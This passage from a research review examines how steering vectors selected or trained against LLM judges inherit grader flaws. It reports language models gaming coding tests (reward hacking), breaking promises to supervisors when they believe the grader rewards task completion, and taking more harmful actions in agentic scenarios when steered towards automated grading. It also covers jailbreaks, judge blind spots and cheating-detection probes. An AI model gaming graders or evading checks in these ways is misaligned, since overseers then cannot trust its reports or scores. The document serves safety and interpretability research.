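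These conversions are only a guide, because Xu and colleagues asked for overall ratings, whereas GRACE's questions are about a concept and about coherence. They also inserted the cues by editing text, and did not test whether a search over steering vectors would find them. They showed that judges have consistent, shared preferences of the kind that selection can pass on, but GRACE's published scores cannot show whether a selected vector has inherited one.

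### Damage that the score leaves out

The judge does not measure some damaging side effects, so it neither rewards nor penalises them directly. Selection can still increase them if they grow along with something the judge rewards.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens by comparing 23 ways of controlling a model, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Its 15 metrics cover the target concept, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, truthfulness, resistance to harmful requests, and how well each method works in other languages and with less training data.

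For methods with an adjustable strength, side effects generally grew as the concept became more visible in the output. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than the main prompting baseline without also doing more overall damage. Several damage measures, such as the knowledge and mathematics tests, have fixed answer keys, so a biased LLM judge can't explain the pattern. However, the overall damage score depends on weighting eleven measures equally, and some methods beat prompting on individual measures.

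The study also shows that a narrower score changes which method ranks first. A common benchmark score in steering research combines an LLM judge's ratings of concept expression, relevance and fluency. A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength from token to token, beats prompting on that score. On the smaller Gemma model, in English, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.31 points on a two-point scale, compared with 0.96 for prompting. It also lowered relevance by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Fluency fell by only 0.07 points, so a judge that rated only fluency would have missed the larger drop in relevance.

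Yang and colleagues used this same combined score to choose each method's strength on the prompts they used for evaluation, which they acknowledge makes the results somewhat optimistic. On Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, with the strength fixed, difference-in-means steering kept its small gain in concept expression, at 0.31 points, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.27 points to 0.61 and its loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The score on English prompts did little to predict these larger losses.

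Weak steering sometimes improved the other measures, so steering does not always do harm. But the curves show that relying on a judge that mainly checks for the concept is risky, because it tends to favour stronger steering, which tends to do more damage. The study did not compare strengths chosen by a judge with strengths chosen another way, so it does not show how much of the damage comes from selection.

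### The safety cost of steering vectors

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can refuse them less reliably when researchers steer it towards something unrelated. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) built difference-in-means vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They sent harmful requests to three models, both plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusal training).

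Steering raised the average share of requests that drew an unsafe response from 24.5% to 35.0% in Qwen2.5 7B, from 9.0% to 26.8% in Qwen2.5 14B, and from 1.5% to 12.5% in Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's share reached 51.2% in the worst combination of trait and attack, compared with a maximum of 4.7% without steering. Even a vector that made Qwen2.5 7B more concise raised the average by 8.0 percentage points.

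Li and Kasneci found that most of this harm was unnecessary. They trained a single direction to subtract from each steering vector, aiming to restore refusals without changing the intended behaviour or making the model refuse harmless requests. The table compares the original and cleaned vectors for Qwen2.5 7B, with every figure measured against the unsteered model.

| Intended behaviour | Behaviour change, original | Behaviour change, cleaned | Unsafe responses, original | Unsafe responses, cleaned |
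|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | +1.10 | +1.11 | +8.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Favouring short-term reward | +1.10 | +1.44 | +4.2 points | −12.0 points |
| Sycophancy | +0.05 | +0.23 | +10.6 points | −5.5 points |
| Conciseness (lower is shorter) | −10.69 | −10.91 | +8.0 points | −12.3 points |

For power-seeking, if an LLM judge scored both vectors on the behaviour alone, a hundredth of a point would decide which one was selected, although their rates of unsafe responses differ by nearly 16 percentage points. The sycophancy vector barely changed sycophancy but still weakened the model's defences.

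This is a blind spot in the grader, not an inherited preference. The judge did not reward unsafe answers. The harm was already present in the vector as the researchers first built it, and selecting by behaviour gave them no way to notice it. The cleaned vectors show that strong steering does not require weakened refusals, so a grader that measured both could find a better vector.

### What agreement with people establishes

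Researchers usually defend an LLM judge by showing that it agrees with human raters, and it often does. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% agreement. Li and Kasneci's judge matched a human annotator on 248 of 250 responses. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, three annotators checked 600 steered outputs, and their agreement with the judge's labels had a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

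These numbers depend on what the judge had to decide. The 94% comes from 102 outputs that one annotator sorted into three broad categories, normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. Half of the outputs were corrupted text, which is easy to recognise. The 248 matches concern whether a model had refused a question, and do not test the judge's scores for the steered behaviour. Telling a refusal from an answer is much easier than telling an output with a concept score of 85 from one with a score of 93, which is the sort of distinction a search relies on to rank its top candidates.

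Language-model judges agree with people less often when the question is a matter of degree. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), a judge matched the human consensus on 99% of sentiment labels but only 73% of fluency labels. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports 82% agreement over 200 steered outputs on whether steering had made a reasoning strategy more explicit, and 75% for step-by-step planning. *MetaSteer* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.70 between a judge's ratings and one person's on 50 outputs. It also notes that in steering research the same model often writes and grades the outputs.

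For selection, whether a judge's disagreements with humans lean one way matters more than how many there are, because random errors partly cancel over 100 questions and consistent leniency does not. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a judge's scores with its authors' blind scores for 1,200 steered continuations, on a scale from 0 to 2. In 176 of them, the authors gave a 1 for a weak link between the response and the instruction, while the judge gave a 2 for a strong link. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports a milder lean toward leniency in a judge that describes the effects of steering. That judge found 98% of the effects that a human annotator saw, but about 10% of the effects it reported were false positives.

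A judge that scores nearly all settings correctly can still overrate the one it ranks first. Suppose a search compares 100 settings whose true scores are spread evenly between 35 and 85. The judge scores 94 of them exactly as a person would and overrates the other six by 20 points. One of those six gets the highest score about 96% of the time. In those cases, the winner's score averages about 99, but its true score averages about 79, compared with nearly 85 for the best setting. The search still finds a good setting, but the score is far too high, and the chosen intervention includes whatever caused the judge to overrate it.

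Human checks on random outputs would mostly miss this, since only 6% of the settings are affected. In both *When is Your LLM Steerable?* and *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, people rated outputs drawn at random from the whole range of models and methods. Robertson and colleagues read several hundred scored responses and found that the judge's scores largely matched human preference, but they give no separate figure for the winning settings.

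*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) comes closer to the right test, because its annotators compared steered responses directly with unsteered ones. The paper concludes that people confirmed the effect the judge reported. Human–judge agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.51, compared with 0.39 between different judges. The 0.51 figure excludes one annotator whose labels matched neither the judge's nor anyone else's. If people also compared a search's winning setting with its runners-up, the results would show whether they prefer the one the judge chose.

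## Directions fitted by gradient descent

In the searches described so far, a judge's scores determine which of several existing vectors is selected. Gradient descent uses the score to build the vector, so an error in the score can affect the direction as well as the choice between directions.

### Training a vector with the model frozen

Meek and colleagues used gradient descent to train vectors meant to stop Qwen3.5-27B from cheating on coding tasks, adapting a method from Dunefsky and Cohan. Training leaves the model's weights fixed and changes only a vector v, which starts as a random direction and acts on the activations at layer 35.

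The training data consist of sentences the model should avoid and sentences it should favour. The sentences to avoid came from transcripts of the model's own reasoning. An LLM judge, GLM-5, labelled the sentences that showed hacking, and a second round of judging kept only the 108 in which the model committed to a hack. The researchers paired each of these with the same six replacements, which begin with lines such as "I should not cheat here" and then recommend submitting an honest attempt.

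For a prompt x and a sentence with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, let p be the probability that the steered model gives to token yₖ after the prompt and the earlier tokens. Each sentence then has one of two losses:

L⁺ = −Σ log p (for a sentence to favour)

L⁻ = −Σ log(1 − p) (for a sentence to avoid)

L⁺ falls as the model becomes more likely to write the honest sentence, and L⁻ falls as it becomes less likely to write the hacking one. Training minimises

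J(v) = Σ max(0, L⁻ − λ)² + Σ max(0, L⁺ − λ)²

where the first sum covers the sentences to avoid, the second covers those to favour, and λ is 5. A sentence stops affecting the vector once its loss falls below 5. For an honest sentence of 15 tokens, that happens when the model gives each token a probability of about 0.72. Meek and colleagues added this limit so that training would not push some examples into incoherence while it was still improving others. After 25 steps, they rescaled the vector and tried it at several strengths.

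GLM-5 affects the vector only through its hacking labels, which had an F1 score of 0.784. It does not score the steered model during training. Training rewards the model for writing certain sentences, which is a proxy for behaving honestly. A vector could in principle make the model promise not to cheat without stopping it from cheating.

### What the tests and the judge can show

The main experiment used 30 coding tasks, with two runs per task. Each task had a version with deliberately corrupted tests that a model could pass only by cheating. The original version, with correct tests, measured whether steering had damaged the model's ability to code. The table compares three strengths of the vector against no steering and against one of the difference-in-means settings.

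| Steering | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Difference in means, strength 6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, strength 12 | 0% | 88% | 77% |
| Optimised vector, strength 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |
| Optimised vector, strength 20 | 0% | 95% | 72% |

The fall in cheating is good evidence that the vector changes behaviour, because the corrupted tests were not used to fit it and their results do not depend on GLM-5's grading. If the vector had changed only what the model said about cheating, the model would have kept passing the corrupted tests. Zero cheating in 60 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. The difference-in-means vector also reduced cheating to zero, so gradient descent was not necessary for this result.

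The rise in the solve rate from 75% to 82% is much weaker evidence. The difference is four tasks out of 60, and the 90% confidence intervals overlap. The strengths on either side gave 77% and 72%, so the average over the three is 77%. Singling out the 82% means picking a high score from noisy results, which together suggest only that the vector did little damage to the model's coding.

An LLM judge decided which submissions were honest. The increase from 60% to 92% may be partly due to the wording of the six favoured sentences, which all mention submitting. A vector that made the model give up sooner could also raise this figure, but it should then lower the solve rate on the original tasks. No clear drop appeared, although a loss of several points could go undetected in 60 runs.

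Meek and colleagues also tested whether the vectors worked outside coding, on 309 natural-language prompts that invite reward hacking. GLM-5 classified each answer as a hack, degenerate text or neither. The original optimised vector reduced hacks from 42% to 23%, but degenerate answers rose from 4% to 11%. The researchers then trained a second version on sentences that rejected cheating without mentioning submission. Raising its strength from 24 to 28 reduced hacks from 12% to 6%, but degenerate answers rose from 6% to 11%, so the share of answers that were neither rose only from 82% to 83%.

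This transfer test can't rule out an inherited blind spot, because GLM-5 both labelled the training sentences and graded the results. If GLM-5 consistently overlooks one kind of hack, training won't discourage it and the final count won't include it. The corrupted tests avoid this problem for coding, but they also miss any side effect that leaves the test results unchanged.

Meek and colleagues tried to read the vectors directly with the J-lens, which translates a direction into the words it most promotes. The top words on the hacking side of the difference-in-means direction included "trick" and "disguised", but the optimised vectors gave an unrelated mixture that included "printStats", "chiefly" and a Latvian word for getting acquainted. This removes an easy way to notice unwanted content in the optimised vectors, though it does not mean that they are faulty.

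### A direction that works by an unused route

A fitted direction can pass a causal test without being part of the computation it seems to explain. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied activation patching, which copies part of an activation from a run on prompt A into a run on prompt B. If the model then responds to B as though it were A, researchers take this as evidence that the copied part carries the relevant information.

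Patching along a direction v of length one changes B's activation to

h_B + (p_A − p_B)v

where p_A and p_B are the positions of the two activations along v. A method called distributed alignment search, or DAS, uses gradient descent to find a v for which this patch gives the desired output.

Suppose n is a disconnected direction, along which the two prompts differ but which later layers ignore. Suppose d is a dormant direction, perpendicular to n, which could change the output but along which the prompts don't differ. An illusory direction combines them equally:

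v = (n + d)/√2

If the prompts differ by Δ along n, their positions along v differ by Δ/√2. The patch therefore adds (Δ/√2)v, which equals (Δ/2)n + (Δ/2)d. The part along n doesn't affect later layers, but the part along d changes the model's output. Patching along n alone would therefore have no effect, nor would patching along d alone, because the prompts have the same value along d.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, so the output always equals the input. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1), and 5 gives (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it should be after a successful patch. But the patch doesn't change the third number, which normally carries the signal. The whole effect comes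 from the second number, which is zero for every ordinary input.

They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John visit a store and John hands some milk to someone, whom the model should name as "Mary". Patching in the name order from a sentence with the names swapped should change the answer to "John". They trained one DAS direction in a middle layer's MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream, the main activation passed from layer to layer.

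| What the patch copies | Reduction in the preference for the correct name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Fitted MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Fitted residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

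A reduction of 100% would remove the preference, and a higher figure means that the patch reversed it on average. Patching the MLP direction had a substantial effect, even though copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore eliminated most of this effect. Such a part can exist because the MLP compresses its 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions with no effect on its output.

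Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates, but these tests did not expose the problem. They also found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The same training objective gave a good result in the residual stream, where the fitted direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most affects the later components that determine the name. Fitting by gradient descent does not always produce an illusion, but a high score on the objective did not distinguish illusory directions from good ones.

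Steering adds a fixed amount along v, so it can activate a dormant part without a disconnected one. In the toy network, adding 2 to the second number alone raises the output by 4. This may be acceptable if researchers only want to change behaviour. But it would be wrong to say that the network stores its input in the second number, and a monitor of that number would read zero on every ordinary run.

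### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's natural activations usually vary in some directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may also include a disconnected part. On their view, such a direction reflects how the network represents information.

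Their counterexample is the direction (0, 0, 1) in the toy network, which picks out the number that really carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives an output of only 1.8. Four-fifths of the effect is gone, so the test would wrongly reject the direction.

That result depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one makes the patch give 5 again, which removes the loss completely, whereas Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss. Rescaling does the same for the illusory direction, because the network has a single output and both remainders point along (0, 2, 1). The toy network therefore gives no evidence either way on whether the test can separate good directions from bad ones.

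Wu and colleagues reproduced the roughly 4% switching rate for the MLP direction and regard it as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a 50% reduction in preference can be trivial, as when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. This objection is weaker here because GPT-2's preference was usually much larger, at odds of about 33 to 1. A typical reduction of 46.7% would bring those odds down to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

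Wu and colleagues make a stronger case against a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, for example to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and tested it on the same pair. A direction could therefore succeed by forcing one answer, without capturing anything general about how the model recalls facts. This criticism does not apply to the experiment with names, which used separate test sentences.

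Later work shows that an intervention's success is less informative when the fitting method is more flexible. DAS is limited to directions and linear subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows any reversible transformation of the activations. It proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible transformation can match any neural network to any algorithm. In the paper's experiments, patches in untrained language models with random weights gave the predicted answer to the name task 100% of the time. A single steering vector is far less flexible, so the proof doesn't apply to it directly.

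### How the training objective shapes the result

The objective used to train a direction can exaggerate its effect, even when the direction is straight. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) measured this by comparing patches along a trained direction with patches that copy the whole activation. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so its effect shows how much the information at that point normally changes the output.

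Suppose changing the input moves a two-number activation by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of both numbers. Copying the whole activation raises the output by 1. Patching along the unit vector (0.924, 0.383) adds (0.854, 0.354) and raises the output by about 1.21. The extra effect comes from moving the second number, which the input change doesn't affect. An objective that always rewards a larger effect will score this direction above (1, 0), which raises the output by only 1.

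Across 14 models and 90 tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz first trained directions at the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input (the natural effect). Directions trained with the usual DAS loss, which rewards a higher probability of the desired answer, exceeded the natural effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. Each model's median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the natural effect. When they trained the same starting directions to match the natural effect, the median result was within 3% of it.

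This is close to a direct test of inheritance, because the models and starting directions were the same and changing only the objective removed most of the excess. The inherited flaw is an exaggerated effect, not a judge's preference for hedging or length. The exaggeration persisted on held-out prompts of the same kind but often disappeared on prompts with a different construction or template.

The size of the effect doesn't show whether a direction acts through the pathway the model normally uses. In the toy network, the illusory direction and the whole activation both produce an output of 5. In GPT-2, the residual direction had a larger effect than the whole residual stream, yet Makelov and colleagues had good evidence that the direction was faithful.

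In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied how interventions change behaviour by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to seven billion parameters. A *hidden pathway*, a term from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), is a part of a model that is inactive on natural activations but affects behaviour when an intervention activates it. The planted pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which interventions relied on them.

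DAS directions were trained to change whether a model continued a sentence with "he" or "she". In models with pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, those pathways supplied more than half of the margin behind the answer in 81–100% of successes. Gradient descent had found a shortcut that normal use of the model would never reveal. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that depended mostly on these pathways from nearly all to under 5%.

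The planted pathways show what gradient descent does when a shortcut exists, but not how often real models contain one. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task did, making them possible cases of a shortcut, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the direction that normally carries the information. Their method often misses pathways in which every neuron stays within its normal range, so the low figures do not rule out other shortcuts.

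### Vectors fitted to an activation oracle

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. *Dreaming Vectors*, a post on LessWrong, describes an attempt to fit vectors directly to an oracle's answers. For example, the oracle received the question "What group of animals is the model thinking about?" and gradient descent adjusted a vector until the oracle gave "Bird" a probability above 99%. The loss was

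L = max(0, L_oracle − 0.01) + 5(‖v‖ − 1)²

where L_oracle is the negative log of the probability of the chosen answer, and the second term keeps the vector's length near one. The experimenter then multiplied the vector by 300 and added it to the activations of the original model, Gemma 2 9B. No examples of the desired behaviour entered the training, so the oracle was the only source of information about the concept.

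Some of the vectors steered the model. When asked for five animals, the unsteered model listed an elephant, giraffe, dolphin, tiger and penguin, while the model with the bird vector listed a sparrow, robin, blue jay, cardinal and wren. The experimenter roughly estimated that most of the concepts tried showed a visible effect about 40% of the time. A vector for "owl" had no effect. The vector for a male user led to men's clothing in the model's answers only when it was subtracted, although the oracle had associated the positive direction with "man". One attempt at that vector also made the model answer in Dutch, which the loss did nothing to prevent.

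The experimenter then added a penalty for changing the model's final-layer activations on neutral prompts. The resulting second bird vector satisfied the oracle just as well but barely changed those activations, with a mean squared change of 1.5 instead of 52. With this vector at the same strength of 300, the model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At 1,000 it became repetitive but still didn't mention birds. The experimenter got the same result in three attempts but found no other concept for which the method worked as reliably.

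The second vector shows that a direction can satisfy a grader of internal activations without having the expected effect on the model. It does not show how often ordinary training would find such a direction, because the extra penalty was designed to produce one. The failures without that penalty are more relevant to normal use, but they have other possible explanations. The oracle received each vector at layer 1, while steering applied it at layer 21, and the experimenter judged success by reading a few answers.

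Nearly all the fitted vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.05 with vectors built from contrasting examples of the same concept. The oracle identified the concept in both kinds of vector, so its confidence did not show that they pointed in almost unrelated directions.

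## Directions that represent the grader instead of the task

Some language models learn during training to recognise when a grader is likely to check their work, which creates another way for a steering vector to inherit a grader's flaws. If a direction in the activations represents "a grader will check this", adding it could make the model behave as if it were being graded. If the judge in a search scores that behaviour highly, the search will keep the vector.

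A vector that represents the grader would trigger whatever habits the model associates with grading, which may differ from one prompt to the next. The vector itself need not represent hedging, length or tone. The model has no access to the judge used in the search, so the vector would raise the score only if that judge rewards roughly what the training graders rewarded. It plausibly does, because developers and interpretability researchers both use language models with written rubrics as graders.

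No published study appears to have observed a selection process choosing a direction that represents the grader instead of the task. The evidence comes from experiments in which researchers built a direction by hand or used fine-tuning to change a model's beliefs about its grader.

### Suppressing grader awareness lowers the reward

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the closest experiment, which used coding tasks from reinforcement learning and a version of the model that differed from the released one. Researchers applied a natural language autoencoder, a network that describes activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each transcript. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. This awareness was most common on tasks that Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit, where it increased during training.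 It almost never appeared in the model's text.

The researchers then built three vectors by comparing activations on "The Assistant is writing code:" with activations on longer versions of the prompt. One version added that the code would be graded, and the other two added that the assistant was exploiting an LLM judge. Steering against these vectors reduced how often the model flagged minor decisions as judgment calls, advertised its good conduct, and declared that it had followed the user's instructions. It also lowered the reward for behaviour, and the most specific vector lowered it most. The content of the solutions seemed largely unaffected, though the researchers did not measure this.

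A search that used this reward to select between steering and not steering would reject all three edits, and so preserve habits that Anthropic describes as "not even obviously desirable". It is less clear whether the search would add a grader-awareness vector, because Anthropic steered only against awareness. Adding awareness might do nothing on tasks where the model already expects a grader. It may have more effect in ordinary use, since Anthropic found little grader awareness in transcripts of its staff using the model.

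Grader awareness is not the only cause of these habits. When the researchers rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits and the reward declined, but grader awareness fell only modestly.

### Behaviour that depends on beliefs about the grader

A grader direction matters only if the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this dependence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They studied checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

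They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The contrast matters because a model that learned only the grader's preference might also attribute it to users and developers.

Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, on a coding task that they could finish only by using it. In an early checkpoint, the copy taught that the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the copy taught that the grader rewarded honesty. In a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The 87% was close to the late checkpoint's rate before fine-tuning, so most of the 78-point gap came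 from teaching the other copy that the grader rewarded honesty.

The same method gave similar results for harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader increased during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems and the promise task, but results were mixed on two of the other main evaluations. Models trained to cheat on coding tests also became more sensitive to the grader. For one style choice, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

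This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make behaviour depend on beliefs about the grader, although the o3 results come from a single training run. It doesn't show that a single direction represents those beliefs, because Højmark and colleagues changed the beliefs by altering the weights. A model's beliefs about its grader can also be wrong. OpenAI gives the example of a model that recognises a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but concludes that the test rewards following them. Making that model attend more to the grader would probably lower its score, so a search would reject the vector.

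### Steering towards automated grading

A September 2026 post, *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, tested a direction that represents whether a script or a person will grade the answer. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt in each pair said that a script would check the answer against the correct one, and the other said that a person would read the answer and rate how good it was. The vector was the average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt at layer 36, just before the model began to respond. The researchers added it at every token, with positive strengths to steer towards automated grading and negative ones to steer towards human grading. The strongest settings often damaged the output, so they put more weight on the middle of the range.

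| Test | Towards automated grading | Towards human grading |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and corporate espionage scenarios | More harmful actions | Fewer harmful actions |
| Blackmail scenario | Slightly fewer harmful actions | No clear change |
| Text-adventure games | More killing and power-seeking, less deception | Less killing and power-seeking, more deception |
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | Lower accuracy | Higher accuracy at moderate strengths |
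| Chess against a very strong engine | More thought about cheating, no clear rise in cheating | Fairer play |
| Three sycophancy benchmarks | Less sycophancy or no change | More sycophancy |
| Mathematics contest | Slightly lower accuracy | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Looking up the answer in a coding project's history | 15 of 100 attempts | 6 of 100 attempts |

Without steering, the model looked up the answer in 11 of 100 attempts, so the last row is suggestive but could be partly due to chance. On ImpossibleBench, another test of cheating on code, steering towards human grading increased hacking. The authors did not expect this and are less confident in it, as they are in the sycophancy results.

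This vector was chosen without using a score. If a score had been used, the steering direction would have depended on the metric. Maximising TruthfulQA accuracy would have meant steering towards human grading, which would also have made the model more sycophantic if the sycophancy results hold up. Hidden coding tests would have given little basis for choosing either direction, because performance on them did not differ significantly.

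Inspecting the vector would probably not have revealed these effects. The J-lens showed words about code and machines on the automated side, and words such as "thoughtful" and "warmly" on the human side. Another model predicted the behavioural results no better from these words than from a description of the prompts.

### Who grades and what earns a good grade

One reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the prompts change both the type of evaluator and the grading criterion. The script checks whether an answer is correct, while the person rates its overall quality. The vector might therefore represent the type of evaluator, the criterion, or both.

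The critic separated them with four conditions, applied to 48 tasks. M and H stand for a machine or human evaluator, and C and Q for grading by correctness or quality. If MC is the average activation for a machine that checks correctness, and so on, then

evaluator direction = [(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]/2

criterion direction = [(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]/2

The first formula changes the evaluator while keeping the criterion fixed, and the second does the opposite. Their sum is MC − HQ, the contrast in the original post.

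The original vector had a cosine similarity of 0.66 with the evaluator direction and 0.76 with the criterion direction. Its component in the plane of those two directions was 87% as long as the full vector, and the remainder, perpendicular to both, was about half as long (0.87² + 0.49² ≈ 1). Some of that remainder probably reflects the critic's smaller set of tasks and wordings. Part of the evaluator direction also seems to concern machines in general, since the original vector had a similarity of 0.54 with a contrast between a computer program and a person archiving the answer, with no grading involved.

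The vector's similarity was only 0.02 with a "ruthless versus ethical" direction and below 0.01 with an "exploit loopholes versus cooperate" direction. It therefore changed harmful behaviour without representing much of either disposition.

Next, the critic removed the overlap between the evaluator and criterion directions and steered with each. The table shows how much each result changed between the negative and positive steering strengths. The "hacking gap" is the difference between an answer's score under a flawed grading instruction and its general quality.

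| Vector and strength | Murder | Leaking | Hacking gap | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, ±0.1 | +34 | +16 | +10 | −4.7 |
| Evaluator only, ±0.1 | 0 | 0 | +11 | −3.2 |
| Criterion only, ±0.1 | +22 | +42 | −3 | −0.6 |
| Random, ±0.1 | +6 | −16 | −1 | +1.0 |
| Original, ±0.3 | +70 | +58 | +27 | −8.5 |
| Evaluator only, ±0.3 | +42 | +8 | +22 | −4.4 |
| Criterion only, ±0.3 | +70 | +54 | +5 | −3.8 |
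| Random, ±0.3 | −18 | −46 | −3 | +0.4 |

Changes in murder, leaking and TruthfulQA are in percentage points, and all others are in points. The critic concluded that harmful actions depend on the criterion, while reward hacking, truthfulness and personality depend on the evaluator. The results at ±0.1 fit this conclusion. But truthfulness does not depend on the evaluator alone, because at ±0.3 the criterion direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy almost as much as the evaluator direction did, while the random vector barely affected it.

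The leaking results are weak evidence of an effect specific to the original vector. At ±0.1, the random vector had an effect of the same size in the opposite direction, and at ±0.3 it changed the leaking rate by 46 points. The murder and leaking rates are all multiples of 0.02, which suggests 50 runs per condition and a margin of error of about 18 points on each difference. The original vector's effect on murder more clearly exceeds both the margin of error and the random vector's effect.

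The personality results were also less uniform than the post suggests. In the critic's test at +0.3, an LLM judge scored the model 34 out of 100 for Machiavellianism both with and without the original vector, although the post reports that steering towards automated grading makes the model more Machiavellian. The evaluator direction raised the score to 44 and the criterion direction lowered it to 27, so the two effects may have cancelled out. Power-seeking did increase with the original vector, from 19 to 33.

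This distinction affects what counts as an inherited flaw. Whether a question calls for one exact answer or a good general response is arguably part of the task, so a search that selected the criterion direction might have improved the model's grasp of the task while causing harm in other settings. The evaluator direction better fits the proposed route for inheriting flaws, because a machine and a person applying the same criterion should give the same answer the same grade.

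Neither direction tests whether attention to grading in general raises scores. Both prompts in each original pair mention a grader, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share. The critic found a similarity of about zero between the original vector and the effect of merely mentioning grading. The post also describes a vector built by comparing prompts about human grading with prompts that did not mention grading. Using it to steer away from human grading did not increase harmful actions in the agentic scenarios, which suggests that the increase there came from the idea of an automated grader.

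The paper interprets its results as a broad change of persona that depends on context. It suggests that automated grading triggers a collection of learned habits, and that Qwen probably doesn't reason much about what a grader wants. Another commenter suggested that a script implies there are no real stakes, so the model treats everything as a game. A search could still select a vector that triggers habits, but the vector's effects would be harder to predict from the judge's rubric.

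### Signals that accompany cheating

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a direction that tracks cheating itself. Goodfire found it by difference in means on simple synthetic code examples. The internet text that strongly activated it included a passage about processors designed to do well on speed tests and another about a mapping system that hid information in its images. Neither passage shows a coding agent cheating, so the direction appears to represent a general idea of gaming a measure. But because both passages describe cheating by something other than the model, a probe based on the direction might also react when a model merely discusses cheating.

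Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three leading open models on three agentic benchmarks. Its examples include copying memorised solutions, recognising an evaluation, and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do the last two and still solve the task honestly. If the labels for a probe count test awareness as cheating, the probe can score well by detecting that awareness, and will then falsely flag honest work.

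Goodfire says that its probes catch hacks missed by monitors that read the model's reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. It proposes using them to stop runs in which the model cheats and to find faulty training tasks, while *Steering RL Training* compares interventions during training. How much a probe helps depends on how well the model hides its hacks. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, the hacks that emerged during training were mostly obvious from the output, so a probe could add little.

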